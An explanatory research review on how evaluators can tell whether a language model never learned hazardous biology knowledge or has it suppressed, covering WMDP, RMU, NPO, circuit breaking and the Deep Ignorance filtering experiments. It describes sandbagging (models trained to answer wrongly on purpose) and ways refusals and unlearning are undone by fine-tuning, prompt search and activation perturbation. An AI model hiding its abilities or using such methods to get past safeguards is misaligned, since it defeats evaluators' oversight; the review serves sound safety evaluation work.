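# Telling from a model's behavior whether it never learned hazardous knowledge

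## Why a model may fail to answer, and what an evaluator can observe

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Some of that text covers science with dangerous uses, such as research on how viruses spread. To keep this knowledge from users, a developer can remove documents before pretraining or alter the model afterwards. Either way, the model fails questions on the subject. An outside evaluator who cannot see the training data may still need to know which method the developer used, because knowledge that remains in a model but does not appear in its answers can resurface.

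*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample question on gene therapy from a public benchmark. The question is which of several viral vectors (viruses that researchers use to carry genes into cells) transfers genes very efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The answer is harmless. Suppose an evaluator asks four models this question in ordinary conversation and none of them answers correctly.

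Four kinds of model may fail to answer a question about a hazardous fact. A filtered model was never trained on the fact, because its developer removed text on the subject before pretraining. An unlearned model learned the fact, but its developer then altered it so that it no longer shows that knowledge. A model that went through refusal training declines requests in this area although it could answer them. The fourth kind could also answer, but someone trained it to hide the ability, for instance by choosing wrong options on purpose.

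A polite refusal does not show whether a model has the knowledge, because a model that never learned it can also be trained to refuse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text out of pretraining and then trained the resulting models to refuse medical questions. The filtered models responded better to refusal training than an unfiltered one did.

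The claim that a model never learned something is about its past, but every test measures the model as it is now. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same parameters, down to the precision at which computers store them, so the parameters alone do not prove which dataset a developer used. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) found that such a coincidence is extremely unlikely with realistic data, and that staging one would require highly atypical training examples. An evaluator therefore cannot prove a model's training history from the model alone, but can gather evidence by finding measurements that come out differently under different histories.

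The natural baseline for such measurements is a never-taught reference, a comparison model trained the same way but without the target material. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define the goal of unlearning as making the altered model behave like one retrained from scratch on everything except the data to be forgotten. Outside evaluators hardly ever have such a model, because making one means repeating the pretraining run. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, that someone has to decide what counts as the target material. A developer who leaves out every copyrighted picture of Spiderman must still decide whether to leave out snapshots of people in Spiderman costumes. Developers must make similar decisions about virology material, and a reference that omits too much would make a properly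 filtered model look as though it had been taught. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers trained both models themselves, as O'Brien and colleagues did with filtered and unfiltered versions of one model.

### The WMDP benchmark

The gene-therapy question comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public test of hazardous knowledge that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of over $200,000. Researchers still use the benchmark. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), for example, uses it to score unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a model that Li and colleagues also applied unlearning to.

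The questions are proxies because a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would help an attacker. The writers instead asked about material close to the hazard, such as a step that comes before it, a neighboring topic, or a component of it. The 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues set aside as too sensitive to publish allow a partial test of this approach. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for treating the public score as a stand-in, though it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

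Li and colleagues argue that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan, but that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. The second inference is sound only if a low score reflects ignorance, which is not the case for three of the four models above.

An evaluator also needs a baseline to judge whether a score is low. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, and on 1,273 questions it will score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% 95% of the time. An evaluator can learn almost nothing from a single question, because a model that is guessing gets it right one time in four. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model with some sense of how people write exams can score well above chance without knowing any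 virology. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to treat every point above 25% as evidence of hazardous knowledge.

Li and colleagues take the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it scores highest. A model tested this way cannot decline to answer, so one that refuses every such question in conversation may still do well on the benchmark.

### What each intervention does to a model

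A pretraining filter removes text from the training data before the model is trained. In the pipeline that O'Brien and colleagues built, a program searches every document for terms typical of writing on biological threats. The list contains about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's plain-language article *Deep Ignorance*. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training set. A small text classifier estimates how likely each remaining document is to concern the target subject, and the developers discard those that score above a chosen threshold. A stricter variant skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more of the terms.

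Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole documents. In one version, the model reads the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. A model that reads the flagged tokens may still form some internal representation of them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to store what the model learns. The placeholder prevents this but makes the text less coherent. Discarded documents leave no trace in the weights, but the model still learns from documents that the filter missed.

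In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes a finished model, training it further on a much smaller set of requests paired with replies that decline them. This changes how the model is likely to respond, but does nothing in particular to its knowledge of the withheld facts. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the harmful internal states as still accessible once something gets past the refusal, and its measurements support this. A refusal-trained Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when asked plainly and with 84.9% under one standard attack.

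RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, interferes with the model's internal processing. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. Li and colleagues choose one fairly early layer, draw a random direction *u* that stays fixed throughout, and then fine-tune the model under two penalties:

- on hazardous text, ‖h − c·u‖², the squared distance between the layer's activations *h* and the random direction scaled up by a constant *c*;
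- on harmless text, ‖h − h₀‖², the squared distance between those activations and the ones the original model produced, *h₀*, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to protect ordinary abilities.

Training reduces both. Hazardous text then produces oversized activations in a meaningless direction, while other text is processed much as before. The effect seems to come from the size of the activations. An earlier version of the method steered activations toward what its designers took to be a novice's representation of the subject, but they later found that the larger activations caused the effect, not the particular direction. Dang, Pham and colleagues argue theoretically that steering activations this way lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

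On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, so the damage was less contained than the overall MMLU score suggests. The hazardous knowledge may also remain in the weights, since RMU updates only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

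NPO, or negative preference optimization, works on the model's answers. It grew out of gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse so that each target answer becomes less likely with every step. Models treated this way soon collapse into gibberish, because the push never weakens. Zhang and colleagues make the push depend on a ratio *r*: the probability that the model now gives to its former answer, divided by the probability that it gave before unlearning began. Relative to gradient ascent, the strength of the push is

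2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ),

where β is a positive setting that the developer chooses. At the start r = 1 and the strength is 1. As the former answer becomes improbable, r falls toward zero and the strength falls with it, so training largely leaves alone what it has already suppressed. The formula contains nothing about activations. A model satisfies it by ceasing to give the old answers, whether or not the facts survive somewhere in the weights.

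Circuit breaking, like RMU, acts on activations, but it doesn't use a random direction. Zou and colleagues run the same harmful text through the original model and the altered one and penalize the cosine similarity of the two sets of activations, which measures how closely their directions match. The penalty falls to zero, and no further, when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones and, the designers hope, are no use for completing the harmful answer. A second penalty keeps activations on harmless text close to the originals. On the Llama 3 model mentioned above, circuit breaking reduced compliance to 1.2% for plain requests and 3.3% under the attack that had reached 84.9%. But the original weights are all still there, because the technique freezes them and trains small additional matrices whose output is added to theirs.

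RMU, NPO and circuit breaking all produce unlearned models in the sense given earlier, but none of them includes a step that checks whether the knowledge is gone. Any knowledge that remains in the weights but does not appear in ordinary answers is suppressed knowledge, which the evaluator has to find.

### Three kinds of access

An evaluator who can only question a model sends prompts and reads the replies, sometimes along with the probabilities of candidate words. This allows a good deal of elicitation, meaning any attempt to bring out the best performance a model is capable of, such as rewording a question, changing its format, or supplying worked examples. But the replies come from a whole product, in which developers can filter the model's inputs and outputs and add their own instructions to every prompt, as Bogen and colleagues describe. A blank or evasive reply may come from that surrounding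 software and carry no information about the weights.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over the weights. *Connecting the Dots*, a 2024 study discussed below, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. An evaluator with this access can plot a recovery curve, which shows performance on the target subject against the amount of further training. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model on unrelated text that contains none of the target knowledge. If the missing answers return, they cannot have come from the new text. However, Li and colleagues recommend that companies apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning, just before the model goes into service. If a company follows this advice, a flat recovery curve would reflect the company's procedure and be little evidence about the model itself.

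Having the weights removes that uncertainty. The evaluator can train the model for as long as the budget allows, with no one intervening afterwards, and can record the activations at every layer. The evaluator can then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information, such as the correct option, from those activations. Another method is the logit lens, which uses the model's own output layer to turn a middle layer's activations into word predictions. Evaluators use both methods to look for answers that the model computes partway through but never gives. They still can't see the training data, so they have to infer the model's training history.

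### Filtered, absent, hard to bring back

An evaluator usually wants to infer that the developer filtered the data, that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the knowledge is hard to bring back. These three claims are easy to confuse, and none of them guarantees the others.

Filters miss some of the material they are meant to remove, and a model can learn from what remains. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English documents that still contained occasional French phrases, and that researchers could get basic French out of it. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case with the image generator CommonCanvas. Its training set contained no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, only personal photographs in which the character happened to appear, but it can still draw him on request. In both cases someone had truthfully reported filtering the data, yet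 the model still had the knowledge.

A model may still learn a fact after a filter has removed every explicit statement of it, if the remaining text implies it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 only on distances and compass directions between well-known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". No single example identified a place, and all the known cities in the training examples were at least 2,000 kilometers from it. Afterwards the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about the country and its food. It is uncertain how far this result applies to hazardous science. The model already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to work out which city the label meant. The ability was also unreliable in these experiments, particularly when smaller models faced more complex patterns. Still, a perfect filter log would not by itself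 show that a model lacks the knowledge.

A model can also lack knowledge when nobody filtered its training data. Rathi and Radford cite work in which researchers trained a fresh model to imitate one that had undergone unlearning, and the copy performed like a model trained only on benign data. The original model had seen the unwanted material, but the copy learned only from outputs that no longer contained it.

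Knowledge that a model lacks may be easy to supply, because filtering can remove facts without removing the ability to use them. EleutherAI reports that a filtered model scored near chance on biology questions when it had to rely on its own weights, but close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract of the relevant paper.

Suppressed knowledge can be very hard to reach with a given tool. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would make the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded in under 50 steps against the original model, but produced only gibberish against the RMU version after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. Two questions are a small sample, but an evaluator restricted to prompts could easily have concluded that the model had never learned the material. Li and colleagues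 also applied the first release of their unlearning method to another model, Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned it on the hacking-related text they had used for unlearning. Its cybersecurity score recovered, but this result is ambiguous too, because training on such text can teach a model the answers as well as uncover ones it already holds.

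## Filtered and unfiltered versions of one model: the Deep Ignorance experiment

To find out which tests distinguish a filtered model from an unlearned one, researchers need models whose training histories they know. O'Brien and colleagues trained such a set from scratch. The models all have 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture and training settings, and differ only in how their training data was filtered. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a general web corpus, and the last 50 billion were for annealing, a final stretch of training on more specialized text. Half of the annealing data was web pages, and the other half was scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction-following examples. Because filtering leaves less text, the filtered models were trained on a small part of theirs twice to reach the same total. Apart from random variation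 between training runs, a difference in score between two of these models therefore comes from the documents that the filter removed.

The models are modest. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions and used their remaining compute for filtered versions. The annealing text included instruction-following examples, but none of the models had refusal training or the separate round of instruction training that turns a finished model into a chatbot. Refusal therefore can't explain a wrong answer, but the results also don't come from the kind of chat product that an outside evaluator usually tests.

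The strong filter used only the blocklist of terms in both phases of training. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the annealing phase it also used the classifier, so it removed only 4.96% of documents. Both filters removed a lot of harmless text. For example, the weak filter discarded a news report on oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short.

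This over-filtering did little visible harm. Averaged over four general benchmarks, the unfiltered model scores 56.05%, the strongly filtered model 55.53% and the weakly filtered model 57.88%, so an evaluator could not detect either filter by looking for damage to general ability.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues made two unlearned models from the finished unfiltered model. They used circuit breaking for the first and circuit breaking plus latent adversarial training for the second. In latent adversarial training, the developer perturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them.

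### Separating knowledge from exam technique

Always choosing the longest option probably scores 46% because exam writers qualify the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones. A model can still know how exams are written after a virology filter has removed its knowledge of viruses.

To measure the problem, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the four answer options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions; if they had guessed independently, they would have done so on about 20 (1,273 × 0.25³). The researchers dropped those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" multiple-choice test.

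Excluding the shortcut questions lowers the weakly filtered model's score from about 41% on the full benchmark to 33.87% on the robust questions. The model scores 56.79% on the shortcut questions alone. An evaluator who expected 25% from an ignorant model would have concluded from the full benchmark that this one knew a fair amount of virology.

The correction may also go slightly too far. The unfiltered model scores 73.33% on the shortcut questions, well above both filtered models, so knowledge helps there too. In one of the discarded questions, about an enzyme that influenza viruses use, only one option is a true statement about how the virus copies itself, so a model that knows textbook virology could pick it without seeing the question. The robust test therefore probably excludes some questions that measure real knowledge as well as exam technique.

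The second correction changes the way of scoring. In a cloze test the model sees the question but no options. The evaluator runs it four times, once for each candidate answer *a*, and computes how probable the model finds that answer as a continuation:

score(*a*) = (1/|*a*|) · Σᵢ log p(*aᵢ* | question, *a₁* … *aᵢ₋₁*)

Here *aᵢ* is the *i*-th token of the answer and |*a*| is the answer's length. Dividing by length keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The candidates never appear together in the model's input, so the model cannot compare them. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above", and kept 1,076.

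### Plain questions

The exact scores appear on the download page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the baseline model of the set. A model that guesses at random will average 25% on both tests. With this many questions, it will score between about 22% and 28% on either test 95% of the time.

| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
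| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Unfiltered, circuit-broken | 29.49% | 29.09% | 43.61% |
| Unfiltered, circuit-broken with latent adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% | 42.73% |

On the cloze test, the strongly filtered model and the circuit-broken model with latent adversarial training each answered 263 of the 1,076 questions correctly. Their scores therefore don't reveal that the first model's training data had hardly any text on the subject, while the second's had all of it.

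On multiple-choice questions, the circuit-broken models, which learned the material, unexpectedly score closer to chance than the filtered models, which mostly did not. This is probably because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of any text on the subject, including the answer options, so the model can't use them to guess well. A filtered model processes the options normally and can still do so. Some of its margin above chance may also come from real knowledge, learned from documents that the filter missed, but the cloze scores suggest that it has little.

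Filtering might have lowered the scores by removing exam-style text, and with it practice at the format, rather than by removing hazardous knowledge. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 further multiple-choice documents, after removing the ones with blocklisted terms. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap of almost ten points between them remained, so lack of practice does not explain it.

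All these comparisons require the unfiltered model. An outside evaluator would have only the filtered one and would have to compare its score with those of other developers' models, which vary widely. On the robust questions, OLMo-2 7B, an open model of about the same size, scores 58.29%, some 15 points above the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model. That difference comes largely from the amount and quality of training, and it is larger than the 8 or 9 points that filtering removed. A score in the thirties could therefore result from filtering or from less or lower-quality training.

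### Prompts and altered activations

More elaborate prompts did not give a consistent signal either. In the few-shot test, O'Brien and colleagues placed 16 solved questions before each new one. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the circuit-broken ones. The researchers also ran an automated search for a single string of text that would make a model answer correctly when placed before any question. The filtered models resisted this attack better on average than the circuit-broken models did. An evaluator who used only one of these methods could therefore have ranked the filtered and circuit-broken models in either order, depending on the method.

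An evaluator with access to the weights can alter the model's activations directly instead of working through the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a perturbation that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to the test questions. They tried this at five depths in the network. The method worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple choice, but not on the cloze test.

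They suspect that the perturbation brought out a general skill at multiple choice rather than knowledge of biology. This is speculation, but the reasoning is sound. Thirty-two practice questions cannot teach the facts needed to answer hundreds of others, so whatever carries over to new questions has to be general, such as a stronger preference for a certain style of option. That preference helps when the prompt contains all four options, but it is little help in the cloze test, where the model has to assign the correct phrase a higher probability than three others without seeing them together.

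An evaluator who treated successful elicitation as proof of hidden knowledge and ran only the multiple-choice version would have wrongly reported that the filtered models were concealing knowledge of virology. Running the same perturbation under cloze scoring takes little extra work and can catch this mistake.

### Training on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on unrelated text distinguishes the filtered models from those treated with circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested it on the WMDP questions along the way. The filtered models' scores did not change. Circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, quickly stopped working, and the models could again answer questions it had made them fail.

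The filtered models serve as a control. If WikiText contained the answers, or if any further training improved performance on these questions, the filtered models would have improved too. They received the same training and did not improve, so the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must already have been in their weights.

Circuit breaking may be fragile in this way because the small matrices it adds to the original weights have to disrupt the activations quite precisely, and further training on anything at all can make that disruption less precise. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place, which fits what they observed. Other unlearning methods alter the weights themselves, and we can't tell from these models whether those methods are undone as easily.

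One failed experiment in Deep Ignorance is a reason to be careful about which text counts as unrelated. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the biology papers to make their facts wrong. One version contained plausible errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other was close to nonsense and full of high-school facts about the parts of a cell. The researchers mixed these documents into the annealing phase of strongly filtered models, expecting the false information to lower scores further, but the scores often rose.

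The models' scores rose after training on false biology documents, which were meant to contain no correct answers. These models had little suppressed knowledge to recover, and false biology should not teach a model true biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents made the models more attuned to biological language, and so better at exploiting regularities in the test. Whatever the cause, a rise in a model's score after fine-tuning on text that resembles the target subject is weak evidence of suppression. The evaluator needs text that is far from the subject, and ideally a second model, known to be ignorant, that gets the same training.

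### Training on the target subject

In the last and most direct test of the series, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific papers, including those the benchmark's questions came from. The training ran for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two high-end processors.

Every model improved with training. O'Brien and colleagues report in their plain-language account that the circuit-broken model returned to the level of the unfiltered one after a small amount of training. The filtered models improved slowly and were still noticeably below that level at the end. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the best methods applied after pretraining.

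These recovery curves are harder to interpret than the WikiText result. The scientific papers contain the answers, so a filtered model can learn from them, and an unlearned model can both learn and recover. Both curves rise, and the evaluator can compare only how fast. That speed depends on the training text and other factors besides the model's history. In a separate run, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 80,000 of the annealing documents that the classifier had scored as most hazardous. This text raised scores less than the same amount of text from the scientific papers did, especially on the cloze test. An evaluator who chose the training text poorly would get a flatter curve and might mistake it for a sign of deeper ignorance.

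The size of the advantage also varies between experiments. Rathi and Radford found that their largest medical model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much training text to recover as one that had undergone RMU. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models with between 35 million and 3 billion parameters that learned from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, with viral proteins removed from their training data. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored performance almost entirely, though larger models needed more computation. Protein models differ greatly from chatbots, but the result shows that a model whose training data really was filtered can still acquire the missing ability when it trains on the right data.

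Slow recovery doesn't prove filtering either. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on a filtered corpus and periodically ran gradient ascent on the unwanted medical knowledge, making the models worse at it as they learned everything else. At one billion parameters, such a model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that was only filtered to match an unfiltered model's ability to predict medical writing. So a developer can produce a model that recovers more slowly than one that was never taught. An evaluator who ranked models by speed of recovery would call it the most ignorant, which may fairly describe what it can do but not how it was trained.

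The flat score during training on WikiText is therefore better evidence about whether a model ever learned the hazardous knowledge than the slow rise during training on biology papers, because its interpretation doesn't depend on how quickly the model learns.

These results also don't extend to every kind of filtered content. O'Brien and colleagues ran similar attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which don't depend on particular facts.

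### Supplying the answer in the prompt

A filtered model does nearly as well as the unfiltered one on biology questions when the prompt contains the relevant abstract. For this open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a question about each one that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. When the researchers added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models largely failed the test, even though the abstracts contained the answers.

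This happens because circuit breaking disrupts the model's activations whenever the text concerns the target subject, whether the information comes from the weights or from the prompt. Filtering the training data changes what the model learns but leaves its ability to understand information in the prompt largely intact.

The contrast is attractive as a diagnostic because it requires only prompts. An evaluator could ask the same questions with and without the relevant passage and see whether the passage helps. If the model cannot find an answer in a paragraph about viruses but easily finds one in an equally difficult paragraph about geology, something other than ignorance is interfering with its handling of virology.

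But interference doesn't prove that a model has hidden knowledge. The models that failed the open-book test had both filtered training data and circuit breaking, so the circuit breaking had very little knowledge to hide. Their failure shows that circuit breaking was applied, but not whether the training data was filtered. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, either. NPO penalizes a model's former answers rather than targeting its activations, so a model altered that way might well read a passage normally while still withholding what it knows. A model trained to hide an ability could do the same. Passing therefore rules out little beyond the kind of suppression that disrupts a whole subject.

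Models with both filtered training data and circuit breaking are the hardest to classify from their answers. According to EleutherAI, they score between 25% and 30% on robust multiple choice and between 23% and 27% on cloze when asked plain questions, about the same as a model trained on unfiltered data with circuit breaking alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that the combination held up better than filtering alone against few-shot prompts and altered activations. But it can also lower general performance, and the MMLU score fell to 39.45% with the strong filter and plain circuit breaking.

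None of the Deep Ignorance models, however, withstood fine-tuning followed by open-book questions. This suggests a way to tell filtering from circuit breaking. An evaluator with fine-tuning access could first train the model on unrelated text until circuit breaking wears off, then repeat the test with and without the passage. If the model can now use the passage but still does no better than chance without it, it probably never had the knowledge. If it does well without the passage, it had the knowledge. The separate results make this outcome likely, but they do not include a test of that exact sequence with WikiText.

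### When a filter removes only part of the knowledge

The Deep Ignorance filters were deliberately strict, and a company that wants to keep its model useful to biologists may choose a less strict one. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a test of such a filter at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to score pretraining documents for harmful information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples.

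At the threshold they highlight, accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, which sounds like a different result until one sees that they count only the part of the score above chance. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above 25% and the filtered model 5.8 points above it:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

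Accuracy above chance fell by one third. Subtracting the chance score is reasonable because a model shouldn't get credit for points it would get by guessing, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each accuracy has an error margin of 0.4 points, and if the errors are independent, the reduction could be anywhere from about 28% to 39%.

The same calculation gives a 42% reduction for the strong Deep Ignorance filter on robust multiple choice and a complete reduction on the cloze test. Anthropic's filter may therefore look weaker than it is, partly because Chen and colleagues tested it only with multiple choice. Some of the 5.8 points that remained after filtering may reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge.

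A filter can also fail without anyone noticing. In Deep Ignorance, the most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what to flag. Adding it as a second stage to the chosen classifier produced a filter that did not reduce the model's harmful knowledge, and the model's score rose slightly. Deep Ignorance suggests that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer who relied only on the classifier's test results could have announced a filtered model in good faith, though an evaluator would have found that it still had the harmful knowledge.

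An outside evaluator could hardly detect a drop of 2.9 points, because they see the 30.8% score but not the 33.7% it should be compared with. On a test the size of the WMDP biology set, a single score near 31% also has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, which is almost as large as the drop.

The Deep Ignorance models include a similar case, in which light filtering and somewhat less training led to nearly the same score on robust multiple choice. A model trained with an extra-weak filter, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents, scored 38.02%. EleutherAI reports that the unfiltered model scored 38.25% at the end of pretraining, before the annealing phase.

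The cloze test does separate these two models, at 29.37% for the lightly filtered one and 36.06% for the unfiltered one. But an evaluator can't reliably infer filtering from a cloze score that is low compared with multiple choice, because ordinary models can show this gap too. In the comparison by O'Brien and colleagues, Google's Gemma-3 4B scores 52.42% on robust multiple choice and only 36.15% on cloze, a wider gap than either Deep Ignorance model shows.

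Fine-tuning on unrelated text such as WikiText is also unlikely to distinguish a lightly filtered model from an unfiltered one. It exposes suppressed knowledge, and a lightly filtered model has none, because it already shows what it learned and never learned what the filter removed. Its score should therefore stay flat, as an unfiltered model's should. Chen and colleagues left further training of their filtered models to future work.

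## Signs of suppression in a model's answers

Fine-tuning a model requires more access than many outside evaluators have. An evaluator who can only send prompts has to look for signs of suppression in the replies. These signs might appear even in replies about unrelated subjects, because the unlearning methods RMU and NPO change weights that the model also uses for other subjects.

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, looked for these signs by training classifiers to tell a model from its unlearned copy. They used four chat models from different developers (Zephyr-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B), according to Papernotes' summary of the study. They made unlearned copies with RMU and with NPO, then gave the originals and the copies the same prompts. Some prompts were WMDP questions on the subject the copies had unlearned. The rest were on unrelated subjects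 and included general academic questions from MMLU and ordinary chat requests from UltraChat.

The RMU copies often write incoherently on WMDP questions, which a human reader could notice, but their answers to unrelated prompts look normal. For example, when asked which of several methods are spatial clustering algorithms, Yi-34B and its RMU copy both correctly chose "all of the above" and gave a sensible explanation.

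The classifiers label one response at a time. In the text version, a language model converts each response into a list of numbers, and a small neural network learns to label each list "original" or "unlearned". Another version uses the final layer's activations, recorded just before the model turns them into word scores. An evaluator can't get these activations from an ordinary chat service.

For RMU, the text results vary widely between models. The middle column below gives accuracy on MMLU prompts, taken from the paper as listed in Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*. The last column gives the best result Chen, Pal and colleagues obtained from each model's activations. Guessing would score 50%.

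| Model | RMU, text of answers | RMU, final-layer activations |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 53.68% | 99.87% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 78.87% | 99.58% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.90% | 99.45% |
| Yi-34B | 95.77% | 99.93% |

NPO is much easier to detect than RMU. On Zephyr-7B, the text classifier could barely detect RMU but identified NPO with 99% to 100% accuracy on all three prompt sets. Papernotes attributes this to NPO's more aggressive changes, which make the model's writing worse in general.

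The paper's abstract reports over 90% accuracy in detecting unlearning on unrelated prompts. This is true for detection from activations, but with text alone, Yi-34B is the only RMU-unlearned model for which accuracy is that high. The abstract also reports that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. In the text results, this trend depends mostly on the smallest and largest models, since accuracy is slightly higher for LLaMA than for the larger Qwen. The four models also differ in many ways besides size.

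The classifier also did better on MMLU because half of its training responses were answers to MMLU questions. The other half were answers to WMDP questions, and when the researchers trained it on those alone, its accuracy on LLaMA's MMLU answers fell to 51.83%. UltraChat is therefore the better test of whether the signs carry over to new kinds of prompts. On UltraChat, the text classifier scored 87.46% for Yi-34B but only 67.60% for LLaMA, and a more complex classifier raised the LLaMA figure by just two points.

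### No earlier version and no filtered model

Chen, Pal and colleagues had both versions of every model. An evaluator of a released model has only one and doesn't know which kind it is. The study comes closest to this situation in a transfer test, which applies a classifier trained on one model's activations to another model.

Chen, Pal and colleagues describe the result as strong generalization, but the individual figures are mixed. For classifiers tested on Qwen, Wizwand lists three accuracies between 95.35% and 99.45% and a fourth of 48.95%, which is no better than chance. The fourth classifier was probably trained on LLaMA, since Papernotes reports that LLaMA classifiers transfer poorly. For classifiers tested on LLaMA, Wizwand lists one accuracy of 99.58% and three between 75% and 82%.

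An evaluator could not make up for a classifier's 75% accuracy by collecting more responses. On an equal mix of original and unlearned responses, a classifier could reach 75% by labeling every unlearned response correctly and mislabeling half of the original ones. It would then label half of an unaltered model's responses as unlearned, however many the evaluator collected. To measure this error rate for a particular model, the evaluator would need the unaltered version.

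The study also compared unlearned models only with their originals. It included no filtered models, so the results don't show whether a classifier can distinguish a model that unlearned hazardous knowledge from one that never learned it. A classifier with only two labels would have to label a filtered model either "original", perhaps because nobody edited it after training, or "unlearned", perhaps because it writes unusually about biology. Researchers could find out which by running the classifiers on the filtered Deep Ignorance models.

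*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, trained matched models with and without the target knowledge. It used them to check how well 13 measures of unlearning tell taught models from untaught ones. It used unlearned models in separate tests of robustness, so it doesn't directly compare unlearned models with untaught ones.

A 2026 competition called SVELA posed almost the same problem that an evaluator faces, but for individual facts. Entrants received a model that had undergone an unknown unlearning procedure and had to decide whether each fact about fictional people was retained, forgotten or never used in training. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli recorded the scores that the model gave to every possible next token, then trained classifiers on simple statistics of those scores, such as their spread.

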